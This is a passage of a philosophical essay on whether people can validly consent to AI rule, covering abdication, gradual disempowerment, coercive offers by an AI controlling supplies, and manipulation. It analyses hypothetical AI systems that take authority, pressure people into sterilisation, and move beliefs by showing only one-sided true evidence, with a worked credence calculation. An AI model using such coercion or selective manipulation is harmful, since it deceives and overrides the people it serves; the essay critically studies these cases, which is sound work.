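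In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argues that rulers hold power on trust for certain purposes, and that the people can remove a legislature that betrays that trust. He also argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that since nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, nobody can give a ruler that power. Locke thought our power over our own lives was limited because we belong to God, and a reader who rejects that reason needs another one.

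Our power over other people is limited. I have no right to cast my neighbour's vote in thirty years' time, so I cannot give that right to an AI. Locke held that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power, because the people delegated it to the legislature alone. A parliament would therefore have no right to hand lawmaking permanently to an AI.

Rousseau objected to abdication more fundamentally. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that nobody in his right mind could give himself away for nothing, and that even someone who could give himself away could not give away his children, who are born free. He thinks a people can hand over power but not its will, because even if it agrees with what a ruler wants today, it cannot agree now to whatever he will want tomorrow. He adds that a people stops being a people if it simply promises to obey.

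One objection is that promises and mortgages also bind people's future wills, but a mortgage specifies what the borrower owes, while a promise to obey leaves that to the ruler. A more serious one is that Rousseau's own social contract requires each person to give himself and all his rights to the community. He replies that everyone belongs to the community, so each person gains the same rights over others that he gives them over himself. That reply doesn't apply to someone who gives up her vote to an AI, because she gets no share in governing in return.

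### One mandate in three versions

Suppose every adult in a small country agrees to let an AI system set the budget, run the courts and command the army. In the sixth year, it closes half the rural hospitals because the money would save more lives elsewhere, but most people want them reopened.

In the first version, the system has a ten-year mandate, and a majority can recall it at any time. Human judges, officers and treasury officials still do part of the work, and for one week a year they run everything without the system. After the hospitals close, the country votes to recall it, and people take over within a month. The decision may be foolish, but they never gave up the right to make it. Their consent was a weak waiver. Without the power of recall, it would have been a strong waiver like the one in the forest, but for ten years instead of an hour.

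In the second version, the grant is permanent, so people have relinquished their authority. They can ask for their hospitals back, and the system may agree, but it doesn't have to. Hobbes would accept this, and so could someone who follows Nozick on slavery, at least for the adults who signed. I think Mill and Locke provide a better case against it. Mill's point about experience applies because nobody in the country knew what it would be like to live under the system for fifty years. The signers also had no right to decide who would govern people born later, and Locke argues that people can transfer only what they have.

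The main argument for giving up authority permanently is that a panicking majority might use a power of recall to throw out a good government. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but they untied him once the ship had passed. His example supports making recall slow, or suspending it for a fixed period, but not abolishing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in favour of handing decisions to AIs that reliably serve human interests, compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. The comparison may be fair about competence, but it doesn't justify a permanent grant of authority, because parents' authority over a ten-year-old ends when the child grows up.

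In a 1789 letter to James Madison, which *Richman on Inalienable Rights* cites, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation cannot bind the next. He calculated that laws, even constitutions, should expire after nineteen years.

In the third version, the country starts with the same ten-year mandate and the same power of recall but stops holding the annual practice week. It renews the mandate twice. By the twenty-sixth year, the last human judges have retired, and nobody has drawn up a budget or commanded a regiment for a decade. When the system closes more hospitals, people vote to recall it. They cancel the recall after learning that wages, trials and food deliveries would stop for months and that nobody knows how to restart them.

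Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not disempower people. Disempowerment becomes permanent when they lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, even if they keep formal authority. By this standard, the third country has abdicated if it cannot relearn how to govern, even though its law is identical to the first country's. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) likewise treats democratic consent as ongoing and revocable.

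The people of the third country agreed to a mandate they could end. They did not agree to abdicate, and their consent doesn't cover a mandate they can't end. They also did not forfeit their authority through carelessness. Feinberg distinguishes forfeiting a right, which means losing it through some fault, from giving it away, and an ordinary citizen did nothing wrong by using a convenient service. She could not have kept the courts staffed on her own. More accurately, people still have the right to govern themselves but have lost the ability to use it. If so, whoever runs the system owes them help in recovering that ability, perhaps by training new judges and returning the courts to them one at a time.

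### Authority that nobody decided to give away

A country could reach the third version without voting on a mandate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small decisions, without any AI system plotting to seize power. They start from the fact that institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. So people influence institutions by working for them as well as by voting and shopping.

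If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that influence weakens. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human analysts worries about falling behind its rivals. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies have less reason to please their citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue do. The companies can also spend their profits lobbying for fewer restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and politicians to keep making decisions in name, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, write the laws and tell them what the law is.

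Each step in this story might have someone's consent without anyone having consented to the whole. A manager agrees to automate her accounts, and a minister agrees to use a drafting system, but neither agrees that humans should stop governing, and nobody asks them. Similarly, if every farmer in a valley sells one field to a different buyer, no farmer has agreed that the valley should stop growing food.

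*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives several replies to the argument that this will happen. It suggests that people who own capital will still have an income when wages disappear, and that governments can tax whatever AIs earn. It also points out that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond. It finds the argument most convincing in versions where AI systems fail to do what people want, or where a few people end up with most of the power. It guesses that *all* humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

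These replies make it less likely that AI systems will end up governing everyone, but they do less to answer the worry about consent. If a few dozen owners and officials keep control, everyone else has still lost authority that they never agreed to give up. And time to respond helps only if people keep the skills they need to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* reports that some alignment researchers would leave the problem of delegating too much to future AIs, which would itself be further delegation.

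Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures that reinforce the drift but not the opposition that would slow it, as when people form movements, go on strike or change their minds about technologies. This is a reasonable criticism of the forecast, since societies rarely give up power without resistance. But if there is resistance, it becomes harder to claim that people consented to the result, because those who lost will have refused.

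### Can silence count as consent?

Someone might reply that people consent to such a change by living with it. Locke needed a similar argument because few people expressly agree to be governed. He held that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country's government tacitly consents to obey its laws, even if she only lodges there for a week or travels on its roads. By this standard, someone who uses AI-run courts and hospitals has consented to them.

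David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country shows consent only if a person could leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Remaining aboard does not show that the man consents to the captain's authority. Citizens of the third country are in the same position. They could recall the system only by risking hunger, and if every other country had made the same change, they could not emigrate either.

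Hume also says that people can give implied consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. This condition is especially hard to meet when change is gradual. The manager who automates her accounts does not think she is deciding who governs, so we can't infer her consent to that from her silence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a related danger, that people may trust an AI's decisions most in areas too complex for them to check. In those areas, people may fail to protest only because they can't see what there is to protest about.

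Silence can be consent. If the head of a committee proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed. They know what she is asking, they have time to answer, and they lose little by objecting. A country could meet these conditions by announcing which powers it proposes to transfer, setting a date for objections and keeping human services running for people who refuse. But a country that did this would be close to holding a vote, and people would still have consented only to an arrangement they could later reject.

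Hume thought we should obey even governments that rule without consent, because society cannot survive without government. A defender of AI rule could likewise argue that we should accept it because it keeps people safe and well fed. That might be a good argument, but it would no longer rest on people having waived their right to govern themselves.

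## Telling an offer from a threat when people are paid or tempted

A woman who agrees to sterilisation because a doctor is holding a gun to her head has not consented, but her agreement may well count as consent if the doctor only offers to pay her taxi fare. Most of the payments and pressures that could lead people to stop having children fall between these two cases.

### Nozick's account of threats

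The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something. He tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, she believes him, and she holds back partly for that reason. If soldiers carry her into an operating theatre, they violate her rights but don't coerce her in Nozick's sense, because she has made no choice. A robber hasn't coerced her either if she refuses to hand over her purse and he runs away.

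Threats and offers can use the same words. "Your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we compare what will happen to a person if she refuses with a baseline, which is what would normally happen to her. The robber will hurt her if she keeps her money, and normally nobody would, so he is threatening her. A travel agent will give her no holiday if she doesn't pay, but she wouldn't normally get one for free, so he is making an offer. Some proposals combine a reward for accepting with a penalty for refusing. Philosophers call these "throffers", and on this analysis they are threats, because refusing leaves her worse off than she would normally be.

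Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave predicted, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer to go unbeaten, so the owner is threatening him.

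Nozick's rule sometimes takes what usually happens as the baseline, instead of what morally should happen. Suppose a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant errand as well. Morally, perhaps he shouldn't sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick compares the demand with that and thinks it is a threat too.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refused, which often means violating her rights. An employer who says "sleep with me or I'll fire you" is threatening his employee, but one who says "do your work or I'll fire you" isn't. On Wertheimer's view, a threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A neighbour who says he will trample a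 woman's flowers unless she signs over her house has threatened her but not coerced her, because she could reasonably refuse.

### Thirty units for sterilisation

Suppose an AI system controls a country's supplies and everyone receives 20 units a year. It proposes to give a woman 30 units a year if she accepts sterilisation. There are three versions of the proposal:

- In the bonus version, she keeps her 20 units if she refuses.
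- In the penalty version, she drops to 10 units if she refuses.
- In the earlier-cut version, she keeps her 20 units if she refuses, but the AI had cut everyone from 40 the year before.

Suppose food, rent and medicine cost 15 units, and people have a right to 20 units in the bonus and penalty versions. In the earlier-cut version, they have a right to 40 because the AI had no good reason for the cut.

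Other philosophers have proposed different tests. Michael Gorr always compares a proposal with the course of events that the recipient would prefer. Harry Frankfurt takes away whatever the proposer contributes and compares the proposal with what is left, which *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, calls the "subtraction baseline". On this test, a merchant who raises his prices is making a poorer offer, not a threat, although his customers are worse off than they were. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, keeps a morally neutral baseline but argues that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from having a feasible alternative that she strongly prefers. Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), uses no baseline and considers how much pressure the recipient is under, given how bad she finds the alternatives.

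| Account | Bonus | Penalty | Earlier cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted baseline | Offer | Threat | Offer by this year's income, threat by last year's |
| Wertheimer's moral baseline | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Nozick | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Gorr | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Frankfurt's subtraction baseline | Threat only if she would have more than 20 without the AI | Threat only if she would have more than 10 without the AI | Threat only if she would have more than 20 without the AI |
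| Zimmerman | Offer, but coercive if the AI blocks better sources of income | Threat | Coercive offer |
| Feinberg | Coercive only if she desperately needs the extra 10 | Coercive | Coercive only if she desperately needs the extra 10 |

Gorr's view is the easiest to reject. The woman would like 30 units without surgery, so his view implies that all three versions are threats. It also implies that an electricity company threatens its customers whenever it refuses to give them free electricity.

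Frankfurt's subtraction baseline seems too favorable to the AI. If the AI grows all the food, she would have none without the AI, so even the penalty version counts as an offer. Frankfurt can reply that exploiting a person's dependency and need is also coercion, but then the baseline no longer settles whether the AI coerces her.

The penalty version is a threat on most of these accounts. The accounts would conflict if the 20 units had been a gift that the AI was free to withdraw. Withdrawing the gift would not count as a threat by Wertheimer's baseline, but Nozick could still call it one because she expected the money and wanted it to continue. Zimmerman gives an example from Daniel Lyons that supports Nozick. A donor who has funded a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He is threatening the college even though he owes it nothing and his aim may be just.

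The version in which income was cut earlier matters most if an AI controls supplies, because it can lower people's income first and make its offer afterwards. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil liberties, then gradually returns them to people who do disagreeable tasks. Each return improves the subjects' current situation, but they need it only because he took the liberties away. Similarly, the AI took 20 units from the woman and now offers to return 10 in exchange for sterilisation.

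If a drought had caused the cut, 40 units would not have been feasible, and Zimmerman would not call the offer coercive. He also thinks intention can matter. In his example, one prosecutor brings a serious charge because he thinks he can prove it, and later thinks of a plea bargain. Another brings a weak charge to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain. Only the second prosecutor's offer seems coercive to Zimmerman. We would therefore need to know why the AI cut incomes, which may be hard to find out. It would be safer to treat the offer as coercive until the AI restores the 40 units or shows that it can't.

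Wertheimer's requirement that she have no reasonable choice makes this case less clear. She can live on 20 units, so perhaps she could reasonably refuse and her consent is valid. But refusing means losing half the income she had a right to, which is a lot to ask. Feinberg's account treats this version the same as the bonus, because she is under the same pressure in both. That may be right about her state of mind, but it leaves out what the AI did to put her under that pressure.

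Zimmerman objects to moral baselines because they make coercion depend on settling another dispute first. If we can't tell whether the AI coerced people until we know what income they have a right to, we are really arguing about fair shares. He thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that an account of coercion should explain this. But Kiener notes in *Coercion* that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit they can't directly explain when it voids consent. I find this a good reason to keep a moral baseline here, since we want to know whether people's consent was valid. Nobody can then judge the AI's proposal without some view about what the AI owes people.

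The same comparisons apply to uploading and to handing over authority. A company that provides free uploading is making an offer if people who keep their bodies can still see a doctor. If it buys the hospitals and closes them, it is threatening everyone who doesn't upload. An AI makes an offer when it promises a town better roads in return for the council's powers, but it makes a threat if it says it will cut off the town's water unless the council hands them over.

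### Taking advantage of someone's need

Sometimes a person is desperate for reasons that have nothing to do with whoever makes the offer. Zimmerman imagines an island with two factories that both offer terrible jobs. One owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and plans to offer him a job the next day that would keep him from starving. The other owner finds him first and makes the same kind of offer. Zimmerman thinks that both owners exploit the man, but that only the kidnapper coerces him.

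Feinberg disagrees. He imagines a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, but Feinberg calls the offer coercive because the mother must accept it or lose her child. Joan McGregor, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, also thinks that bargaining power can be enough for coercion. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of her dependence on him and his influence over whether something terrible happens to her.

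Suppose a drought leaves everyone with 12 units, which is less than they need, and an AI with full warehouses offers 30 to anyone who accepts sterilisation. A woman who agrees in order to feed the children she already has is in much the same position as the mother in Feinberg's example. Zimmerman might call this exploitation, since the AI didn't cause the drought. If the AI had bought up all the grain beforehand, he would probably call it coercion, as he does when someone quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges a sick person an outrageous price.

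Exploitation can void an agreement even when it isn't coercive. If a passer-by agrees to save a drowning man only in return for his life savings, Zimmerman thinks the man's promise is probably as void as if the passer-by had thrown him in. A court can refuse to enforce that promise, but it can't undo a sterilisation, and surgical reversal often fails. So someone has to stop an exploitative offer before the operation.

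### Can an offer be too good?

Now suppose the woman can live well on 20 units and the AI offers her 300. She would lose nothing she already has by refusing, but she may find the offer impossible to resist.

Medical researchers face a smaller version of this problem when they pay volunteers. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, distinguish three worries that people call "undue inducement":

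- Money might make volunteers misjudge the risks.
- It might tempt them to hide an illness that should exclude them.
- It might be irresistible to people who don't want to take part.

Studies suggest that large payments don't distort people's perception of risks and may make them more cautious. Payment leads some volunteers to lie, but it isn't clear that larger sums make this worse.

Al and colleagues think incentives should be small because large payments can be irresistible. They argue that a person's choice is less voluntary if she would rather not join a trial but enrols because she needs the money. They also worry that large sums would attract mostly poor people, who would then bear more than their share of the burdens of research. They suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros until there is better evidence, not counting travel costs or compensation for time and inconvenience. They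 cite a survey of 610 American research-ethics professionals in which 97 per cent accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers, but only 58 per cent accepted paying them as an incentive.

The evidence for the worry is weaker than the argument makes it seem. Al and colleagues admit that there is too little research on how incentives affect voluntariness. Jennings and colleagues, whom they cite, found that offering £100 in an invitation letter raised the number of people who consented by 5 per cent. This shows that the payment increased consent, but not that anyone found it irresistible.

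Defenders of high payment say that an offer adds an option without taking any away. *Payment in challenge studies*, which concerns trials that deliberately infect volunteers, applies Wertheimer's test and concludes that payment can hardly be coercive, because a volunteer can still decline. *Compensation for cures* adds that experts are unlikely to know better than a well-informed volunteer whether the money is worth the risk. On this view, stopping her from taking the money fails to respect her choice.

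Ordinary cases count against treating the size of a reward as a kind of force. Many people would leave their jobs if they didn't need the pay, but they have still agreed to work. We also don't usually excuse people for giving in to temptation. Someone who commits murder for ten million dollars remains responsible for it, however hard he found it to refuse. The comparison with crime isn't decisive, because, as Kiener explains, pressure too weak to excuse a serious crime might still be enough to void consent.

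The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that large payments to trial participants are acceptable because ethics committees have already rejected trials with unreasonable risks. If no such committee reviews the AI's offer, someone who misjudges it has less protection, and she may have to live with the result for fifty years.

I think an offer of 300 units leaves her consent valid if she could refuse and still live decently on what she has a right to. The sum is a reason to make her wait a month and hear from people who regret similar choices, but not a reason to overrule her. If a million women accepted on those terms, the country might lose a generation without the AI coercing any of them.

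### Sterilisation for money and under pressure

Governments and charities have paid people to accept sterilisation. The largest campaign was in India during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. In 1976 it raised the payment to 150 rupees for people with two children or fewer, 100 rupees for those with three, and 70 rupees for those with more. Surgeons sterilised about 8 million people in the financial year 1976–77, roughly three times the number from the year before. The Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

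The campaign used penalties and force as well as payments. Officials withheld salaries from teachers who did not bring in enough people for sterilisation, and in some places refused ration cards, licences or housing to people without a sterilisation certificate. Police also rounded men up. A man who was sterilised to keep his job was responding to a threat, even though he was also paid 150 rupees.

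Later governments kept paying but relied less on open threats. In November 2014, more than a dozen women died after operations at camps in Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had sterilised 83 women in a few hours. Newspapers reported that the women were to receive about 1,400 rupees each. *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* (2016) began with a camp in a Bihar school where a surgeon operated on 53 women in about two hours. The Supreme Court told the government to end such camps within three years and warned against fixed targets, because health workers who must meet them may pressure people into operations. The court did not forbid payment, and it had already accepted one penalty for having children. In 2003 it upheld a Haryana law that barred people with more than two children from holding village office.

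Similar cases occurred in the United States, where a federal judge found in *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974) that officials had coerced an indefinite number of poor people into sterilisation by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits. Federal rules issued in 1978 normally require a thirty-day wait before a federally funded sterilisation, and staff must tell patients that they will not lose benefits if they refuse. The International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics advised in 2011 that a woman's consent to sterilisation should never be a condition of medical care, social assistance, employment or release from an institution. The threat in *Relf* is easy to condemn on almost any account, but the federation's advice would also rule out some offers, such as a new benefit for women who agree to be sterilised.

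Project Prevention is closer to the bonus version. Barbara Harris founded it in California in 1997, after adopting four children of a woman who used drugs. It paid drug users $200, and later $300, to accept sterilisation or long-acting contraception. By 2010 it had paid more than 3,000 people. Someone who refuses loses nothing she already had, and Harris's supporters say a drug user may have her own good reasons for not wanting another child. Critics reply that a person in withdrawal may agree to almost anything for $300 and that the programme mainly attracts poor people.

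I think the critics' best argument is that a woman who can't think past her next dose isn't competent to make a permanent decision that day, whatever anyone pays her. She may still be able to make one later. Offering her a reversible contraceptive first, and sterilisation only after a period without drugs, would respect her choice better than either paying her on the spot or refusing to deal with her.

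### When the alternative is simply more attractive

Even without being offered money, people might come to prefer affectionate, amusing AI companions and absorbing virtual worlds to raising children. If parents can use them too, nobody is demanding that people stay childless, so there is no threat even on broad accounts of coercion. An alternative can draw people away just by being good, though a company that designs a companion to turn its users against their families raises a question about manipulation.

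The political theorist Jon Elster gives a different reason for doubt in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox stops wanting the grapes when he can't have them, without noticing that this is why. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can have, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who has learned from living in both the city and the country that she prefers the city won't usually change her mind just because it becomes easier to move.

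A man who could easily have had a family, but decides against children because he likes life with his companion better, isn't like the fox. But if most women his age prefer their companions to dating, he may find no partner, and after a few years he may tell himself that he never wanted children. The same could happen to a couple who can't afford a home with a second bedroom. To find out whether their preference is adaptive, we could ask whether they would change their minds if a partner or a bigger home became available.

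An adaptive preference doesn't by itself void consent. Elster was mainly criticizing the utilitarian idea that society should aim to satisfy whatever wants people have. A woman who has adapted to childlessness still has the right to decide about her own body, however she came to her preference. But her contentment is poor evidence that she lost nothing. A government that deliberately made family homes unaffordable could not defend itself by pointing out that people no longer wanted them.

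There is little evidence on whether AI companions affect partnership or plans for children. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University reported in *Counterfeit Connections* (2025) that 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner, including 31 per cent of young men and 23 per cent of young women. But trying a chatbot once is very different from giving up on marriage, and people who already have trouble finding a partner may be more likely to try one.

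Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Four weeks is also too short to learn anything about births.

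Older research gives some evidence that entertainment can affect family size. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied the spread of a Brazilian television network whose serials mostly showed small families. They estimated that access to its broadcasts reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 5 per cent. Viewers may have copied the families on screen, whereas a companion might take the place of a partner. To test this, researchers would have to follow companion users and similar non-users for years and count how many found partners and had children.

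## Telling persuasion from manipulation

An AI system could try to get people to stop having children just by talking to them, without threatening or paying anyone. Suppose a woman of thirty who has always wanted a family talks about this with an AI every week for a year, and by the end she no longer wants one. Her income and options are the same as before. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but perverts the way she reaches decisions. Whether her consent is valid therefore depends on how the AI changed her mind.

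Most medical ethicists think manipulation undermines consent, but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics a man might try on a woman who has rejected his reasons, such as charming her, exaggerating, nagging, sulking, making her feel guilty or making her doubt her own judgement. These tactics are neither force nor honest argument, but that isn't enough to make them manipulative, because plenty of harmless influence is neither. For example, someone might wear a good suit to an interview to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify.

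### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, and the best examples are extreme. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) takes one from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a professor, Beth, into working harder. Beth never considers whether to change, because the psychologists put the new motives directly into her mind. If an AI removed people's wish for children in this way, nobody would call the result consent.

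The account is weakest on ordinary manipulators, who need their victims to think. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to attract religious voters. The candidate manipulates these voters through their reason, because his plan works only if they infer from the quotations that he is like them.

A looser version holds that manipulators interfere with reasoning without stopping it entirely. In another of Gorin's examples, officials frighten the public through a compliant press before proposing a security law, because frightened people give too much weight to safety. An AI that wanted authority could do something similar by publicising every fatal mistake by a human judge or pilot in the month before a referendum. But we then have to say which appeals to emotion distort reasoning. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also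 frighten people, and they don't seem manipulative even when smokers learn nothing new from them.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account especially influential. The definition explains why it is manipulative to exploit a bias that someone doesn't know she has. It also fits a common worry about AI, since a user can't see why a system chose one sentence over another.

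The account of manipulation as hidden influence has trouble explaining why a teenager who nags her parents for a phone is manipulating them, because they know what she is doing. Radim Belohrad has suggested that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but the teenager doesn't hide her intention either. The account also implies that an influence stops being manipulative once it is disclosed. But if an AI told a man that it was about to make him feel guilty for wanting a son, and then did so every night, the announcement would hardly make the guilt a fair way to change his mind.

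### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. We should also pay most attention to what matters most to the choice we face. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear case, because he gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and a jealousy that Desdemona's conduct doesn't warrant.

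The ideals in question are the manipulator's own, just as a liar is someone who says what *he* thinks is false. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account "influencer-centered" for this reason. If an AI sincerely believes that life is mostly misery and fills people with despair, it has not manipulated them in Noggle's sense, because it thinks despair is the right response. Jason Hanna would measure the despair against an objective standard instead. That seems fairer to the people in despair, but it means we can't tell whether the AI manipulated them until we know how bad life really is, which is much of what they were arguing about. Still, some errors are easy to identify on any view, because people can check factual claims, such as the claim that most parents regret having children.

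Accounts that define manipulation as trickery have the most trouble explaining cases of pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook called Mark who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He may mean it, and she may believe him, so he hasn't obviously tricked her.

Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. An AI companion that became cold whenever its user mentioned dating would apply the same kind of pressure. This account fits nagging and emotional blackmail well, but it doesn't fit Iago, who misleads Othello without penalizing him for refusing. Most of its defenders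 claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

Joel Rudinow described manipulation in 1978 as either trickery or pressure, but that leaves open why the two belong together. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, proposes that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives the victim a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets the victim to act against their better judgement, as when a father buys his daughter a phone to stop her nagging though he still thinks she is too young for one.

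This fits the father but not everyone who gives in. Klenk describes Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in because he needs a cheap room in a fraternity house. Taylor may be right that the room is worth a hangover, in which case he has made no mistake, even though his housemates have pressured him. Noggle could reply that they have only set him unpleasant terms, but then Taylor's case is not the standard example of peer pressure that it seems to be.

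Because of these difficulties, Cohen (2025) gives up on a strict definition. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways and to various degrees, with no sharp boundary. That may well be true of the word "manipulation", but someone deciding whether a particular woman's consent is valid still needs to know which resemblances matter.

### Not caring about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator picks a way of influencing someone, but not because it would show her reasons. He thinks other accounts are wrong to focus on what the manipulator intends to do to his victim. For example, a school cafeteria manager might put salad at eye level only because that gets pupils to eat it, without wanting them to form faulty beliefs about salad.

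This account is useful for AI. Suppose engineers train a system to increase the number of people who sign a pledge to have no children. The system tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones that get signatures. Some of these frighten people and others flatter them, though no engineer asked for either. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, perhaps nobody has manipulated anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to avoid this conclusion, such as holding that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blaming the designers for taking too little care. Klenk's account needs no special rule for machines, because the system selected its messages for their effect, regardless of whether they gave anyone a reason to sign.

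But the account seems to condemn too much. It would cover a barrister who chooses a sound argument only because it will win over the jury, and the man in the good suit, who didn't choose the suit to reveal reasons for hiring him. It also doesn't settle whether the person influenced can consent, since someone may be well informed even by a negligent influencer. If a surgeon who cares only about his fee happens to tell his patient everything she needs to know, he has behaved badly, but she can still consent to the operation. Similarly, a careless AI might happen to give a couple a fair and complete account of the case against having children, and they could then make up their minds as well as anyone could.

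### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself.

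James doesn't lie, apply pressure or exploit a bias, yet it is hard to deny that he is a manipulator in some sense. One could defend the bypassing account by replying that Jacques's reasoning failed, because he had no good reason to die even if the arguments about God were sound. On that view, our reason is meant to help us recognize the reasons there really are, and James got Jacques to miss them. Gorin still thinks the account fails.

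The implications for consent are less clear. An argument against having children is no weaker for coming from an AI that wants the farmland. A listener who can examine the whole question for herself loses little by not knowing what the AI wants. The motive matters much more if she relies on the AI to choose which arguments she hears, because the AI may leave some out.

Suppose a man gives 10 per cent credence to the claim "we should have no more children". There are forty true points worth considering, twenty for the claim and twenty against. Each point in favour has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which means he would be 1.2 times as likely to come across it if the claim were true as if it were false. The reverse is true of each point against. If he heard all forty, they would cancel out and leave him at 10 per cent.

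An AI tells him only the twenty in favour. He treats them as a fair sample of what there is to know, so he multiplies his odds by 1.2 twenty times:

- Starting odds: 1/9, or about 0.11
- Combined effect of twenty points: 1.2^20, or about 38.3
- Final odds: 38.3/9, or about 4.26
- Final credence: 4.26/5.26, or about 81 per cent

Each point raises his credence only a little. The first takes it from 10 per cent to just under 12, and it doesn't pass 50 per cent until the thirteenth. The calculation assumes that the points are independent, so the effect would be smaller if ten of them made the same point about climate change. Even so, the AI has moved him from thinking the claim very unlikely to thinking it very likely without saying anything false.

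He is mistaken about how he came to hear the points. If he knew that the AI would have found twenty favourable points whether or not the claim was true, hearing them should hardly change his view. If he guessed that it had left out one opposing point for every two points it told him, he would end at about 41 per cent.

This isn't manipulation on a strict bypassing account, because the man reasons throughout, or on a pressure account, because he could stop listening without penalty. It is manipulation on Noggle's trickery account if the AI knows that he takes the points for a fair sample. It is also manipulation on a hidden-influence account, unless he could easily discover the selection. On Klenk's account, the AI manipulated him if it chose those twenty points because they would move him.

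Choosing which points to mention can't be wrong in itself, since no friend would list all forty in conversation. A barrister tells the jury only what helps her client, but the jurors know this and then hear from the other side. An AI could meet the same standard by telling the man that it is arguing for one conclusion and showing him where to find the best case against it. If he then heard the other twenty points, he would return to 10 per cent. The danger is greatest if everyone consults the same system and nobody else puts the other case. A company selling uploading could mislead people in the same way by showing them twenty truthful interviews, all with uploaded minds who are glad they uploaded.

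### Six tactics compared

Suppose an AI wants a woman to decide against having children. It could use any of these tactics:

- **Open argument:** it states its aim, gives both sides and answers her questions.
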